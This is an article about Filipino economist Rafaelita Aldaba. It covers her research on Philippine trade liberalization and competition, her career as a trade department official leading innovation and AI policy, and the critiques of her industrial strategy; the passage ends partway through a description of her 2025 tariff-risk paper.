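# Rafaelita Aldaba: from trade economist to innovation and AI policymaker in the Philippines

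## Education, posts and departure from the trade department

Rafaelita M. Aldaba is a Filipino economist who spent about two decades as a researcher, mostly at the Philippine Institute for Development Studies (PIDS), and then about ten years as an official at the Philippine Department of Trade and Industry (DTI), which also handles consumer protection. From 2019 she was an undersecretary, ranking just below the department's head, and she led its Competitiveness and Innovation Group (CIG). Her career matters to Philippine AI policy because the CIG produced the country's first national AI roadmap in 2021, and a second roadmap and a state AI research centre in 2024. The Asian Development Bank credits her with initiating the first roadmap in *Rafaelita Aldaba*, a speaker biography on its Development Asia website, though speakers often supply such text themselves.

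### The institute, the ministry and the way between them

PIDS is the government's economic policy research institute. Its economists publish research on trade, firms and markets, but they have no funds to give industries and no power over their taxes. The DTI has some money for industries and some power over their taxes. DTI's *Directory of Key Officials* (2025) lists groups that cover product standards, consumer complaints, import rules, trade negotiations, small businesses and a network of regional offices. Several agencies operate alongside these groups, including the Board of Investments, which promotes industries and seeks investors. According to DTI's *The Organization*, the department set up the CIG to serve the president's economic agenda on competitiveness, innovation and ease of doing business.

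Aldaba has worked on industrial policy in both places. Industrial policy is government action intended to change what an economy produces, commonly through subsidies, tax incentives, training and research support. Lower tariffs also change what an economy produces, but by exposing firms to foreign competition and letting the weaker ones shrink. With industrial policy, officials decide which activities the country should have more of, such as chip design as well as chip assembly, and spend money or forgo taxes to get them. Aldaba wrote in a May 2025 column on the PIDS website that jobs and investments "are outcomes, not automatic consequences of growth". In this view, a country has to build productive capacity and competitiveness before it can count on either.

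A researcher can move from one institution to the other because the president appoints a department's top officials directly and need not choose career civil servants. The 2024 biographies in DTI's *The Executive Committee* show varied routes to these posts. One undersecretary had run communications for Unilever, and another was a former congresswoman and business journalist. Leonila Baluyut, an assistant secretary in Aldaba's group, had worked her way up from financial analyst in a DTI regional office, serving for over three decades.

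Appointees have less job security than people like Baluyut. When Ferdinand Marcos Jr. succeeded Rodrigo Duterte as president on 30 June 2022, his first memorandum circular declared vacant every government position whose term ended with Duterte's, according to Manila Bulletin's *Panga named PEZA OIC* (2022). Aldaba, a Duterte appointee, stayed on as undersecretary. The circular also started the dispute that briefly put her in charge of another agency six months later.

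### Training and posts to 2019

Aldaba took all three of her degrees at the University of the Philippines: a bachelor's in business economics, then a master's and a doctorate in economics. According to a DTI notice on the PIDS website, she attended advanced studies in international economic policy research at the Kiel Institute of World Economics in Germany in 1989 and managed inter-agency research projects from 1991 to 2009. She received her doctorate during this period, in 2007, according to *Rafaelita Mercado Aldaba*, her author page on RePEc, the international index of economics papers.

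At PIDS she rose to senior research fellow. DTI's *About the Undersecretary* calls her "a researcher turned policymaker" and says she designed and managed projects with the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and the Japanese and American aid agencies. She also worked for the Asian Development Bank as a team leader and as an expert on trade facilitation, which means making customs and border procedures quicker and cheaper. The dates of that work are unclear. The DTI notice places it after "her stint at PIDS" but then gives the years of her project management, so the bank work may have overlapped with her time at the institute or followed it. The RePEc listing includes a 2013 working paper on Philippine enterprises and employment that she wrote for the bank with two co-authors. From 2012 to 2013 she was acting vice president of PIDS, her last post there before she joined the government.

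Aldaba most probably moved to the DTI, as assistant secretary for industry development, in 2014. The two notices announcing her appointment are undated. Both also mention Ceferino Rodolfo, an academic from the University of Asia and the Pacific whom the department had taken on "early this year", and the DTI notice lists his previous post and hers as ending in 2013. This suggests 2014, though late 2013 is also possible. Benigno Aquino III was president in both years, so Aldaba held posts in the department under three presidents.

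Aldaba and Rodolfo joined the Industry Development and Trade Policy Group under Undersecretary Adrian Cristobal Jr. In the second notice, also on the PIDS website, Cristobal called the appointments timely because the country was widening its trade talks and the department was in the middle of its Industry Roadmaps Project, an effort to improve competitiveness. The Philippines was then preparing for possible free trade negotiations with the European Union and was already negotiating a regional agreement across Asia. Aldaba was an obvious hire because she had spent years writing about free trade agreements and small firms. Both stayed, and by 2024 they sat on the DTI's executive committee as undersecretaries of neighbouring groups.

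Duterte signed Aldaba's appointment as undersecretary on 15 February 2019. The Inquirer's report, *Duterte appoints new set of gov’t officials* (2019), lists her with others appointed that day, including a deputy customs commissioner and a deputy head of civil aviation. It gives her rank and department but does not mention a group. According to the DTI's biography, she headed the CIG and oversaw three bureaus, which covered competitiveness, trade and industrial policy research, and the accreditation of bodies that test and certify products. She also sat on the board of governors of the Board of Investments.

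### A few hours at the economic zone authority

Aldaba became officer-in-charge of the Philippine Economic Zone Authority (PEZA) on the morning of 14 December 2022 and had lost the post by mid-afternoon. PEZA registers companies in the country's economic zones and administers their tax incentives. It is attached to the DTI, and the trade secretary chairs its board, but it runs its own affairs.

The trouble had begun that summer, when the Marcos circular appeared to vacate the post of PEZA's director general, Charito Plaza, because she was a Duterte appointee. Trade Secretary Alfredo Pascual put the agency's most senior career officer, Tereso Panga, in charge. ABS-CBN's *Who heads PEZA?* reported that Plaza considered herself chief until the presidential palace itself named a replacement. Pascual in turn affirmed Panga's term until 31 December 2022 or until a replacement took over, whichever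 came first.

By December the dispute had reached the Commission on Appointments, the body of legislators that approves cabinet members. At Pascual's confirmation hearing, Representative Johnny Pimentel attacked him for replacing Plaza with Panga. Four PEZA employees had also complained of unfair dismissal, demotion or being left without an assignment. Panga answered in Manila Bulletin's *PEZA employees rally behind OIC Panga* (2022) that three of the four had reached the end of their contracts, and that he had issued 24 orders moving staff in 2022, compared with Plaza's 104 the year before. The employees' association supported Panga.

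Pascual then told Panga, on the evening of 13 December, that a new caretaker would take over the next day. Manila Bulletin's *PEZA leadership thrown into confusion again* (2022) describes what followed. On Wednesday morning Pascual signed an order making Aldaba officer-in-charge with immediate effect, on top of her work as undersecretary and without extra pay. Panga announced the change on PEZA's website and asked staff to support her. Shortly after 2 pm the DTI's press office told reporters that a second order had revoked the first, and PEZA took its announcement down.

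A third order, issued after 6 pm, gave Aldaba the much smaller role of "Supervising Undersecretary" of PEZA for policy and programme coordination. An unnamed official quoted in Manila Bulletin's *3 department orders issued in a day but confusion at PEZA lingers* (2022) said that a supervising undersecretary could not legally perform the functions of any position inside PEZA, from director general down to zone manager. She would stand in for Pascual as chairman of the board, a role limited to supervising policy. The order did not define her duties. It was mainly a defence of Pascual's authority over agencies linked to the department, citing the Administrative Code of 1987.

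The first designation lasted only hours, and Pascual gave no real reason for making or revoking it. The revoking order cites only "the interest of the service" and the continuous delivery of government services. Aldaba seemed a sensible choice of caretaker, since she already helped govern the Board of Investments and had published on investment incentives. Given the timing, Pascual may also have wanted to remove a grievance while legislators were weighing his confirmation. Nobody involved has confirmed that on the record, and it would not explain the reversal that afternoon. The Manila Bulletin's reports include no comment from Aldaba.

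Daily Tribune's *Trade Usec Áldaba named PEZA OIC* covers only the first order, and Panga kept the job. On 23 January 2023 the president's executive secretary, Lucas Bersamin, directed him to continue until told otherwise, according to Manila Bulletin's *Panga to remain PEZA OIC, says Malacanang* (2023). Marcos signed his appointment as director general on 23 March, as PortCalls' *Marcos appoints Panga as PEZA chief* reported. It is unclear how long Aldaba's supervising role lasted. By January 2025 the DTI's directory placed PEZA under the investment promotion group, outside the CIG.

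### Departure from the department

Aldaba left the DTI between early December 2024 and 22 January 2025. No announcement of her departure seems to exist, so this range comes from documents dated before and after it.

She was in office when the department launched its AI research centre on 3 July 2024. DTI quoted her as undersecretary in a 17 October release on the country's innovation ranking and reported her remarks at an AI roadshow for small businesses on 21 October. The last dated trace of her in the post comes from a summit on Tatak Pinoy, a programme to help Filipino firms make more sophisticated products. IBC 13's *Tatak Pinoy para sa Kaunlaran* dates the summit to 4 December, and DTI (2024) still called her undersecretary in its release about the event, issued on 12 December. The CIG's page in the directory of 22 January 2025 no longer lists her and shows Nylah Rizza Bautista as the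 group's head.

That leaves a window of about six weeks if the December release gave her title correctly as of its publication date, or about seven if it gave her title as of the summit. Her formal retirement date could differ slightly from the day she handed over the group.

The only published explanation of the departure is in the May 2025 column, which describes Aldaba as having "recently retired" from the department but gives no date or reason. The DTI had already changed secretaries by then, and a release of 3 August 2024 by DTI (2024) records the handover from Pascual to Cristina Roque, previously the undersecretary for small business. Aldaba worked under Roque for at least four months, and there is no evidence connecting Aldaba's departure with Pascual's.

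Bautista took over the group at one grade below Aldaba's rank. The directory lists her as assistant secretary and supervising head, and she held the same title at an awards ceremony on 27 March 2025, which Daily Guardian covered in *DTI Backs Digital Arts as Economic Driver*. It is not clear whether an undersecretary later took the post. Aldaba had been an undersecretary for nearly six years, under two presidents and three trade secretaries, and Development Asia describes her as "one of the longest serving" undersecretaries the department has had.

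By May 2025 she had become a strategic advisor at the Department of Education. According to Development Asia, the post covers the Education Center for AI Research (E-CAIR) and the secretariat of the Philippine Qualifications Framework. E-CAIR took over from the DTI's AI centre in February 2025. The framework is the national scale for ranking qualifications, from vocational certificates to doctorates. She also returned to PIDS as an emeritus fellow, and within months of leaving the trade department she wrote a discussion paper there on the new American tariffs and what they meant for Philippine exports.

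## Research on trade, competition and industry at PIDS

In much of her work at PIDS up to 2013, Aldaba studied whether firms compete harder, become more productive and innovate when their country cuts its tariffs. The Philippines was a good place to study this because it had protected its manufacturers heavily and then removed most of that protection. From the 1950s to the 1970s, its governments imposed high tariffs and import quotas, and they also limited the number of producers in industries such as cars and electrical appliances. They began dismantling most of these measures in 1981, and by 2004 the average tariff was 6.8%. Even so, manufacturing grew slowly and its share of the economy fell.

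Economists expected lower tariffs to make imports cheaper, forcing local producers who had been charging well above cost to cut their prices and accept thinner margins. The weakest firms would close, and their workers and capital would move to better firms, which would have to improve because they were less protected from imports. In *The Impact of Market Reforms on Competition, Structure and Performance* (2005), Aldaba called competition the main channel from trade reform to economic performance, and argued that the gains depended on whether firms could adapt. In other papers she tested individual links between these effects, and several turned out to be weak.

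### Measuring protection and market power

The tariff on a product is a poor guide to how much protection its maker enjoys, because the maker may also pay tariffs on inputs. Aldaba preferred the effective rate of protection, which measures how far tariffs raise a producer's value added (the value of the output minus the cost of the inputs) above its free-trade level. For a product with one kind of input, the formula is:

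effective rate = (output tariff − input share × input tariff) / (1 − input share)

The input share is the cost of inputs as a fraction of the product's value, both at world prices. Suppose a product sells for 100 pesos on the world market and contains 60 pesos of inputs, leaving 40 pesos of value added. A 20% tariff on the product lets a local producer charge 120 pesos, while a 5% tariff on inputs raises their cost to 63 pesos. Value added rises from 40 to 57 pesos, so the effective rate is 42.5%, more than twice the tariff on the product.

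If the same firm exports, it receives only the world price of 100 pesos but still pays 63 for its inputs. Its value added drops to 37 pesos and its effective rate is −7.5%. Philippine exporters faced this penalty, although the government let many of them import inputs duty-free or claim the duty back. In *Twenty Years after Philippine Trade Liberalization and Industrialization* (2013), Aldaba put effective protection in 2004 at about 20% for manufactured goods that compete with imports and −1% for exportable ones. The average for all sectors had fallen from 49% in 1985 to 10.9% in 2004. (For 1998 she gives 14.75% in a table and 8.59% in the conclusion; the first figure fits the rest of the series.)

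Aldaba acknowledged the limits of the effective rate. The calculation assumes that firms keep the same technology regardless of tariffs, and that buyers treat local and imported goods as perfect substitutes. Her estimates also use only tariffs, so they leave out quotas and other import controls.

Aldaba measured market power with the price-cost margin, which is price minus marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), divided by price. *Assessing Competition in Philippine Markets* (2008) estimated an average margin of 29% for Philippine manufacturing, equivalent to charging 100 pesos for a product with a marginal cost of 71. Under perfect competition the margin would be zero. Company accounts do not show marginal cost, so researchers have to infer it or use average costs instead. A wide margin is an imperfect sign of weak competition because it can also come from an efficient factory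 or a better product.

### Imports as discipline, and the cement exception

Aldaba tested the first link, from imports to margins, in her doctoral dissertation, *Imports to discipline the market* (2007), which she wrote under the economist Raul Fabella. She found that for manufacturing as a whole, margins fall as import competition rises, as the theory predicts.

Domestic production nevertheless became more concentrated during the reforms. On average, the four largest firms in an industry accounted for 71% of value added in 1988 and 81% in 1998. Such figures can be misleading because a dominant local producer may still face many foreign rivals, so Aldaba scaled the ratios down by the share of imports in each market. The adjustment lowered the 2003 four-firm ratio for textiles from 67% to 4%. For cement, the ratio fell only from 53.0% to 52.7%, which implies that imports supplied less than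 1% of the market.

Cement producers had a history of collusion, which the government tolerated during the years of protection. According to an article from Action for Economic Reforms, a Philippine policy group, the tariff fell from 50% in 1979 to 5%, but producers in the deregulated industry raised prices together from 1999, despite weak demand and excess capacity. The article reports a price-cost margin of 42%. Aldaba (2000) asked in a PIDS policy note whether the cartel had returned.

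She took up the question again in *Can Imports Discipline Collusive Firms?* (2008), after the multinationals Holcim, Cemex and Lafarge had entered the market. She used a conjectural variations model, in which each firm chooses its output based on how it expects rivals to react. If firms expect rivals to match a cut in output, they can keep prices high without a written agreement. Aldaba added the import share to the model and found that imports did not seem to affect profitability or competition. According to Action for Economic Reforms' *Revisiting the Cement Cartel Issue*, the version in her dissertation used firms' financial statements and physical capacity, and showed collusive behaviour by the leading firms.

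She concluded that trade liberalization cannot substitute for competition policy. The cement case supports this only in part. Local producers also used anti-dumping and safeguard measures, which are extra duties on imports judged unfairly cheap or harmful to domestic industry. The Supreme Court voided the safeguard duty on cement in July 2004, and imports then rose slightly. Because so little foreign cement came in, the study provides little evidence about the effects of large volumes of imports. The import share is also an imprecise measure of competition, because the threat of imports can restrain prices. A competition law would not by itself have removed a government-imposed duty.

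Aldaba (2000) had already argued that liberalization does not by itself guarantee effective competition, and that without a competition law, large firms, including multinationals, might abuse their position. In her 2008 review of Philippine markets, she extended the argument to deregulation and privatization, calling such reforms necessary but insufficient. The Philippines later created a competition authority. Its study of manufacturing, *Competition in Philippine Markets* (2020), begins its literature survey with about eight pages on her findings.

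### From thinner margins to research spending

Even where imports reduce profit margins, it is unclear whether firms will innovate more. Joseph Schumpeter argued that monopoly profits fund and reward research, so competition could reduce it. Others reply that firms innovate to escape their competitors. Philippe Aghion and his co-authors combined the two ideas. In their model, competition encourages innovation in firms that are level with their rivals but discourages it in laggards, which expect little reward for catching up.

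In *Trade Reforms, Competition, and Innovation in the Philippines* (2012), Aldaba estimated how tariffs affected manufacturers' margins, and then how the resulting changes in margins affected spending on research and development. She used government survey and census data from 1996 to 2006, with three years missing, and her main regressions had 8,263 observations. When she followed the same firms over time, a tariff one percentage point lower was associated with a margin about 0.7 points lower. A margin one point lower was associated with extra research spending of about 0.11% of value added, a sizeable effect given that the average firm spent only 0.5%.

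The evidence for the first of these results is much stronger than for the second. Aldaba marked the effect on research as significant at the 10% level, a lenient standard, but the coefficient is 1.63 times its standard error, just short of the 1.645 that a two-sided test at that level normally requires. The effect was significant at the 10% level under a second method, designed for data in which many firms spend nothing on research. But it was not significant under either method when she replaced tariffs with effective protection rates. Aldaba suggested that this might be because those rates leave out import controls.

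She also split the firms by how much their industries traded. The evidence came mainly from industries with substantial imports and exports, such as semiconductors, garments and car parts, which made up nearly four fifths of the observations. She found no strong evidence among industries that faced imports but exported little. This result fits poorly with the theory, because those industries had the highest tariffs and the widest margins, and so the most to lose from foreign competition. But the group had only 775 observations, so the analysis could have missed a real effect.

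Another problem with the design is that it assumes tariffs affect research only through margins, whereas a firm may also do more or less research because imported machines and materials have become cheaper. The paper gives some support to the idea that competition encouraged innovation in the most trade-exposed industries, but it does not establish this for Philippine manufacturing in general.

The record on productivity is similarly mixed. In *Does Trade Protection Improve Firm Productivity?* (2010), Aldaba studied a liberalization that she described as incomplete and reversed midway, and she found some evidence that lower protection raised firms' productivity. Yet she estimated that total factor productivity, the output that labour and capital do not account for, fell by 3.4% in manufacturing as a whole between 1996 and 2006. It rose by 9.5% in leather and fell by 5.4% in wood, paper and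 publishing. The two findings are compatible if firms that faced more import competition did better than the rest while productivity fell across the sector as a whole.

### Wages and the retreat to simpler work

Aldaba found a less encouraging response to competition in *Impact of Trade Liberalization on Wage Skill Premium in Philippine Manufacturing* (2013). The skill premium is the ratio of the average wage of managers and office staff to that of production workers. In textbook theory, trade narrows this premium in a country with plenty of unskilled labour, because exports raise demand for that labour. However, the premium has often risen in other countries, including by about 68% in Mexico between 1987 and 1993.

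Using firm data for 1996, 1997, 1998 and 2000, Aldaba found that lower effective protection reduced the premium. She interpreted this as firms reacting to imports by moving into products with less value added and buying components abroad that they used to make themselves. Such work needs fewer skilled workers. For skill-intensive products, however, lower tariffs on trade within Southeast Asia were associated with a rising premium.

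The result depends on the measure of protection. Ordinary tariffs had no significant effect when Aldaba compared each firm with itself over time. In the raw data, the premium grew from roughly 62% in 1996 to 73% in 2000 as protection fell, so her finding depends on the statistical controls for firm size, capital and other traits. She inferred from wages that firms retreated to simpler work, but did not observe them dropping product lines.

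Other economists found that trade played a smaller role. Hasan and Chen (2003), whose work Aldaba reviews, found that tariff cuts had no significant effect on manufacturing employment or hours, though the cuts were associated with lower industry wage premiums in capital-intensive industries, especially for skilled workers. Hasan and Jandoc (2010) attributed slightly less than 17% of the rise in wage inequality between 1994 and 2000 to trade. According to World Bank figures that Aldaba cites, the share of manufacturing workers with at least some secondary education rose from 60% in 1988 to 78% in 2006, while their pay advantage over less-educated workers fell from 59% to 39%. The larger supply of educated workers could have caused that fall even without tariff cuts.

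The wage study seems to conflict with the innovation study, which found that competition pushed firms towards research. The two findings may hold for different firms. Under Aghion's model, capable firms should upgrade and laggards should give up, and Aldaba's result for skill-intensive products is consistent with this. If so, the effect of a tariff cut depends heavily on what firms can already do, which gives a government a reason to help them improve their capabilities.

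### Policy reversals and the car industry

Aldaba still did not defend tariffs. The government had planned a uniform 5% rate, but in 1999 it raised tariffs on textiles, garments, petrochemicals, paper and pocket lighters. In 2003 President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo's government raised rates on many goods that the country produced and lowered them on goods that it did not. A manufacturer's effective protection increases when the tariff on its finished product rises or the tariff on its imported inputs falls. Average effective protection for manufacturing rose only from 9.4% in 2003 to 10.0% in 2004, but the increases favoured particular industries.

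The title of a 2005 paper in the RePEc listing, *Policy Reversals, Lobby Groups and Economic Distortions*, shows her judgement plainly. In the innovation study, Aldaba called for a review of the selective increases and warned against officials deciding which firms should survive. In the 2013 review, she added that reversals make reform less credible. Firms that expect protection to return have less reason to become efficient and more reason to lobby.

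Cars were her main example of protection that had failed to build an industry. For almost three decades the government had a local content policy meant to make assemblers use Philippine parts. By Aldaba's account, domestic suppliers still provided only 10 to 15% of the parts that assemblers needed. Many small parts makers used technology more than 20 years out of date, had poor quality control and lacked the skills to design moulds or make tools and dies.

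She called for an active government role in the car industry in her 2008 paper, *Globalization and the Need for Strategic Government-Industry Cooperation in the Philippine Automotive Industry*. This was five years before the 2013 review and in the same year that she argued cement needed competition policy.

### The step to industrial policy

In *Twenty Years after Philippine Trade Liberalization and Industrialization*, Aldaba extended that call to manufacturing generally. The paper reviews the reforms alongside national statistics. Manufacturing grew by 0.9% a year in the 1980s, 2.5% in the 1990s and 3.9% from 2001 to 2011, but its share of employment fell from 11% in the mid-1970s to 9%. Its share of output fell from 25% in 1990 to 21% in 2010, while Thailand's rose from 27% to 35%.

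Exports had grown, but machinery and transport equipment, chiefly electronics, rose from 22% of the total in 1988 to 66% in 2008. Most of the electronics work was assembling, packaging and testing semiconductors from imported materials, with few local suppliers. Manufacturing also had a "missing middle" of medium-sized firms. Those with 100 to 199 workers made up only 0.9% of manufacturing establishments in 2006, and Aldaba took the lack of new ones as a sign that large incumbents faced little threat.

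She recommended better infrastructure, stronger regulators, more investment in education and continued liberalization, all of which a supporter of open markets would also want. She also called for "strategic industrial policy and carefully designed subsidies" for innovation, research and training. She wanted electronics firms to move into more valuable work and local parts makers to supply large companies. These subsidies are compatible with her opposition to tariffs, since paying for training need not shield a firm from competition. But officials would have to choose priorities, and her own account of the history of protection shows how readily firms capture such choices.

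Two decades of lower tariffs had plainly not produced rapid industrial growth, and Aldaba identified real gaps in skills and suppliers. Her view that the Philippine government could fill those gaps with subsidies remained a hypothesis. The review compares periods and countries but does not estimate what would have happened under another policy, or test whether subsidized firms did more research or trained more workers than similar firms without help. Tax incentives for favoured industries had also existed since 1967, through the same decades of disappointing results.

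Other economists explained the disappointment differently. Erlinda Medalla, whose 2002 assessment Aldaba discusses, thought that manufacturing was still adjusting to the reforms. A strong peso may also have contributed to the delay by making Philippine goods expensive abroad just as the economy opened. In *Has the Philippines forever lost its chance at industrialization?*, Jeffrey Williamson and Emmanuel de Dios date the country's exit from the group of industrializing economies to 1982, early in the tariff reforms. They consider liberalization as one cause alongside political instability, weak institutions, emigration and Dutch disease, in which large foreign earnings push up the currency and hurt other exports. Research subsidies would do little to address most of these causes.

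Aldaba's argument was circulating before PIDS issued the review in March 2013. She had presented a preliminary version in January 2012 at the Board of Investments, which she later helped govern. In January 2013, Action for Economic Reforms' *A New Industrial Policy for the Philippines (Part 1)* opened with almost the same words as her introduction.

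## Industrial and innovation policy at the trade department, and the case made for it since

At the DTI, Aldaba could try the approach she had recommended at PIDS, which was to help firms with skills, research and suppliers while leaving them open to imports. Her means were limited, because the CIG's three bureaus dealt with policy research, competitiveness and accreditation. According to the DTI, she also led the department's work on start-ups, creative industries and Industry 4.0, the use of connected machines, data, robotics and AI in production. The department ran one programme for start-up founders with a basic working product, another for those beginning to sell, and a third to help start-ups find business and funding abroad.

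Aldaba's seat on the Board of Investments brought her closer to a stronger policy tool, tax incentives. The CREATE tax law offers qualifying companies an income tax holiday of four to seven years and a special 5% tax on gross income for five to ten years. But she was only one of the board's governors. In *Philippine industrial policy journey*, an article in the Philippine Review of Economics, Aldaba (2024) was still asking the government to align its list of favoured investments with the department's industrial strategy.

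### From roadmaps to an innovation strategy

The department drew up a plan for 16 priority industries in 1998, but dropped it after the Asian financial crisis and a change of government. In 2012 it started again with PIDS and industry groups, this time by asking what was holding each industry back. Companies complained of expensive power and shipping, smuggling, red tape, scarce skills and missing suppliers.

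Copper illustrates the supplier problem. The Philippines exports all its copper ore, while its one smelter imports all the ore it uses. The smelter exports all its output because no local plant turns copper into rods. Philippine makers of vehicle wiring harnesses, a major export, therefore import every rod they need.

The department combined the roadmaps in a Comprehensive National Industrial Strategy, which Aldaba dates to 2014 in her slides *Navigating a New Era of Reciprocal Tariffs* (2025). Officials at the Board of Investments, called industry champions, were to meet companies regularly and work out which obstacles the government should remove. The priorities included car parts, tools and dies, furniture, steel and shipbuilding. The consultations produced long lists of recommendations. In her 2024 account, Aldaba does not say how many the government carried out, but she says the copper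 gap and most of the other obstacles remain.

In 2016 the department revised this strategy as the Inclusive Innovation Industrial Strategy (i3S). It added a diagnosis that Philippine firms did little research, had few links with universities and were poorly placed to adopt Industry 4.0. The main new tools were support for start-ups and a network of regional innovation centres, the first four of which opened in 2019. Congress also passed two laws to support innovation and start-ups, one of which provided for an innovation fund of about $20 million.

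The third version, which Aldaba dates to 2022, is called a strategy driven by science, technology and innovation. It responded to the pandemic, when the country could not make enough protective equipment for its hospitals. The department had asked manufacturers to convert their plants, and a group of garment and electronics companies invested $35 million and created 7,450 jobs making masks and coveralls. That is the most concrete result in Aldaba's account, though it came during an emergency, when demand was obvious.

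The later strategy also covered digital technology, services and agriculture. Its tools included the CREATE incentives, a shared description of the skills that different jobs require, a planned demonstration factory and the AI roadmap. Aldaba acknowledged that the digital programmes needed "a more permanent budget".

### How the regional centres work

The Regional Inclusive Innovation Centers are meant to turn university research into products that local firms can sell. Aldaba called them the "linchpin" of the new industrial policy. In *Industrial policy for innovation* (2024), she and Fernando Aldaba explain why such research seldom reaches the market. Universities judge their researchers by publications, and academics can earn more from private consulting than from joint projects with industry. Companies find universities complicated to deal with and often do not know what the researchers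 there work on. The two sides also disagree over who should own the resulting patents.

Despite the name, a centre is mainly a network. The pilots began as a virtual platform linking universities, companies, farmers' cooperatives, start-ups and government offices. Local governments, laboratories, business incubators and investors can also take part. The work runs roughly as follows:

1. The members in a region choose an industry and identify its problems.
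2. The DTI and the Department of Science and Technology train them to develop research ideas and design solutions.
3. Researchers and firms carry out studies or adapt existing technology.
4. The network helps with patents, finance and business advice so that somebody can sell the result.

Cebu chose electronics and semiconductors, and companies there are planning research and training with universities. Legazpi is looking for ways to add value to pili nuts, a local crop. Davao and Cagayan de Oro chose coffee, cacao, fruits and nuts. Farmers of these crops struggle with pests, poor planting material and a lack of facilities for handling the harvest. Davao also has an app that helps small firms find government services.

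The department added four centres in 2021, and there were 13 by June 2024. Their number is weak evidence of how well they work. Neither of the 2024 articles includes a budget for the centres or an example of a product that one of them has brought to market. The Davao app is the only finished output that the Aldabas describe.

### How far manufacturers were from Industry 4.0

The department surveyed manufacturers' use of technology in 2019. It emailed 1,276 questionnaires and got 144 replies, a response rate of 11%. The questions covered eight areas, including production planning, maintenance, quality control and cybersecurity. Each firm received a total score from 0 to 40, which Aldaba (2025), in the slides *Artificial Intelligence and Industrial Transformation*, divides into five bands:

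| Score | Technology use | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | None | 6 |
| 9–16 | Very low | 58 |
| 17–24 | Low | 55 |
| 25–32 | High | 18 |
| 33–40 | Very high | 7 |

In the 2024 article, "very low" roughly means running a factory on spreadsheets and "low" using a stand-alone database. Only the top band involves Industry 4.0 technology. About 58% of firms had no production equipment connected to a network, and 53% tracked production on paper.

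The article also breaks down 140 of the firms by size. Of the 92 micro, small and medium-sized firms, 86 were in the bottom three bands, compared with 29 of the 48 large ones. This supports Aldaba's argument that most small manufacturers were far from Industry 4.0. The overall totals probably overstate how close the industry was to it, because large firms made up a third of the sample but are a tiny minority of Philippine manufacturers. Firms interested in technology may also have been more likely to reply. Aldaba was still using these results in June 2025, although they predate the pandemic, which pushed businesses to go digital.

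Most of the smaller firms had heard of Industry 4.0. Firms cited money, market conditions and poor digital infrastructure as barriers to adopting it, and a research network can do little about any of these.

### The case for innovation, and de Dios's objections

Aldaba's first 2024 article builds on her PIDS research and again combines open markets with help for firms, now including help with adopting new technology. She cites a 2020 version of her study of tariffs and research spending as showing a significant effect, although her 2012 estimates were only borderline significant.

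In the second article, Rafaelita Aldaba and Fernando Aldaba of Ateneo de Manila University argue for public support of innovation. When a company develops something new, other firms learn from it, so society gains more than the company does and private firms invest too little. The Aldabas want targeted grants, government purchases of innovative products and more public research spending. The Philippines spent 0.32% of GDP on research in 2018, compared with about 1% in Malaysia.

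To show that innovation raises productivity, the Aldabas review studies of how a firm's research spending leads to new products and processes, and how these raise its output per worker. European studies mostly find these links. In Italy, new processes, which usually came with new machinery, raised productivity more than new products did. But a study of Chile, the only developing country in this part of the review, found no significant effect of research spending or innovation on productivity. The Aldabas suggest that poorer countries also need better finance, infrastructure and skills. That is plausible, but it weakens the case for centring the strategy on research.

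The journal followed the article with a critical comment, Emmanuel de Dios's *Comment on "Industrial policy for innovation"* (2024). De Dios argues that the Philippines is far from the technological frontier and will gain most by catching up, which firms can do with existing machines and software. In his view, a lack of credit, unclear property rights or rigid regulation usually stops them. The 2019 survey supports this, since firms ranked money as their biggest obstacle.

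The disagreement is partly over the meaning of "innovation". De Dios reserves the word for what is new to the world, while the Aldabas use an international statistical definition that includes anything new to the firm. They also write that latecomers can start by adopting or adapting technology that others invented.

It is harder to answer De Dios's objection that the favoured industries cover almost the whole economy, so that "there is really no priority". He adds that a general research laboratory would not solve this, because someone writing AI software and someone improving a car factory's robots need different skills and equipment. The list in Aldaba's first article supports his objection, as it ranges from chemicals, steel and coconuts to creative industries, digital health and flying cars. In the same issue, Manuel Montes argues that a genuine industrial policy chooses losers as well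 as winners, but neither of the Aldabas' articles names any losers.

De Dios would start with the companies that control a technology. The government would offer them the specific workers and infrastructure they need and, in return, set milestones for sharing technology with local firms. He also thinks officials pay too much attention to manufacturing and too little to outsourced business services, which he considers the country's most competitive and innovative sector. The Aldabas discuss that sector, including a call-centre company that has moved into analytics and consulting, but propose no comparable bargain with leading firms.

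The issue contains no reply from them, but they may have answered some of the criticism by rewriting their article. The printed version lacks the list of industries and several phrases that de Dios quotes, and according to the journal's preface, authors revised their papers after a discussion in October 2024.

### Why the strategies changed so little

In *Institutional Design for Industrial Transformation*, a University of the Philippines policy brief, Annette Balaoing (2025) finds that decades of industrial initiatives "largely failed to produce deep structural change". She considers both the 2014 strategy and i3S well designed, but thinks they failed because agencies worked separately, nobody enforced performance targets, and the government did not coordinate its purchasing and training with the development of local suppliers. More than 80% of the resources for promoting investment went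 to tax incentives, which rarely required firms to improve their technology.

Balaoing calls the regional centres innovative and collaborative but says they lack a strong national mandate. In Thailand, by contrast, a legally established authority with its own financial powers coordinates investment, infrastructure and training in an industrial region. Thai firms must also complete a technology assessment before they can get targeted support. The DTI assessed 144 manufacturers in 2019, but Philippine agencies do not require a similar assessment from firms seeking incentives.

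Aldaba's own figures fit the verdict of little structural change. Manufacturing's share of GDP fell from 19.1% in 2016–2019 to 18.6% in 2021–2023, and its share of employment fell from 8.6% to 7.8%. Exports became less diverse as electrical machinery rose from 38% of the total in the 2010s to 49% in 2020–2023. In the 15 years from 2006, the Philippines added 30 new export products worth $4.68 billion, while Vietnam added 41 worth $145 billion. In her May 2025 slides, Aldaba describes the 2000s to the 2020s, which include her decade at the department, as a period of "limited implementation" of industrial upgrading.

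These figures cannot show how the country would have done without the strategies, especially since the pandemic falls in the middle of the period they cover. They also do not prove that better institutions would have been enough. Balaoing cites Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia as models alongside Vietnam, but manufacturing's share of GDP has fallen from its peak in all three.

Balaoing places some hope in the Tatak Pinoy Act of 2024, which requires a funded multiyear strategy and creates a council to oversee it. She warns that without real influence over budgets, the council will become one more advisory body.

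### The tariff paper of 2025

After leaving the department, Aldaba applied the same argument to a new problem. On 2 April 2025 the United States announced "reciprocal" tariffs, with a rate of 17% for the Philippines. Aldaba (2025), in the discussion paper *Navigating a New Era of Reciprocal Tariffs*, compared the country's exposure with that of Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. She scored each country from 1 (low risk) to 4 (very high risk) on five measures and took the simple average:

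- the tariff rate
- the tariff bill as a share of its exports to the United States
- the share of those exports that the tariffs exempt, with a larger share lowering the score
- the strategic importance of the affected goods, which she judged herself
- the share of all its exports that go to the United States

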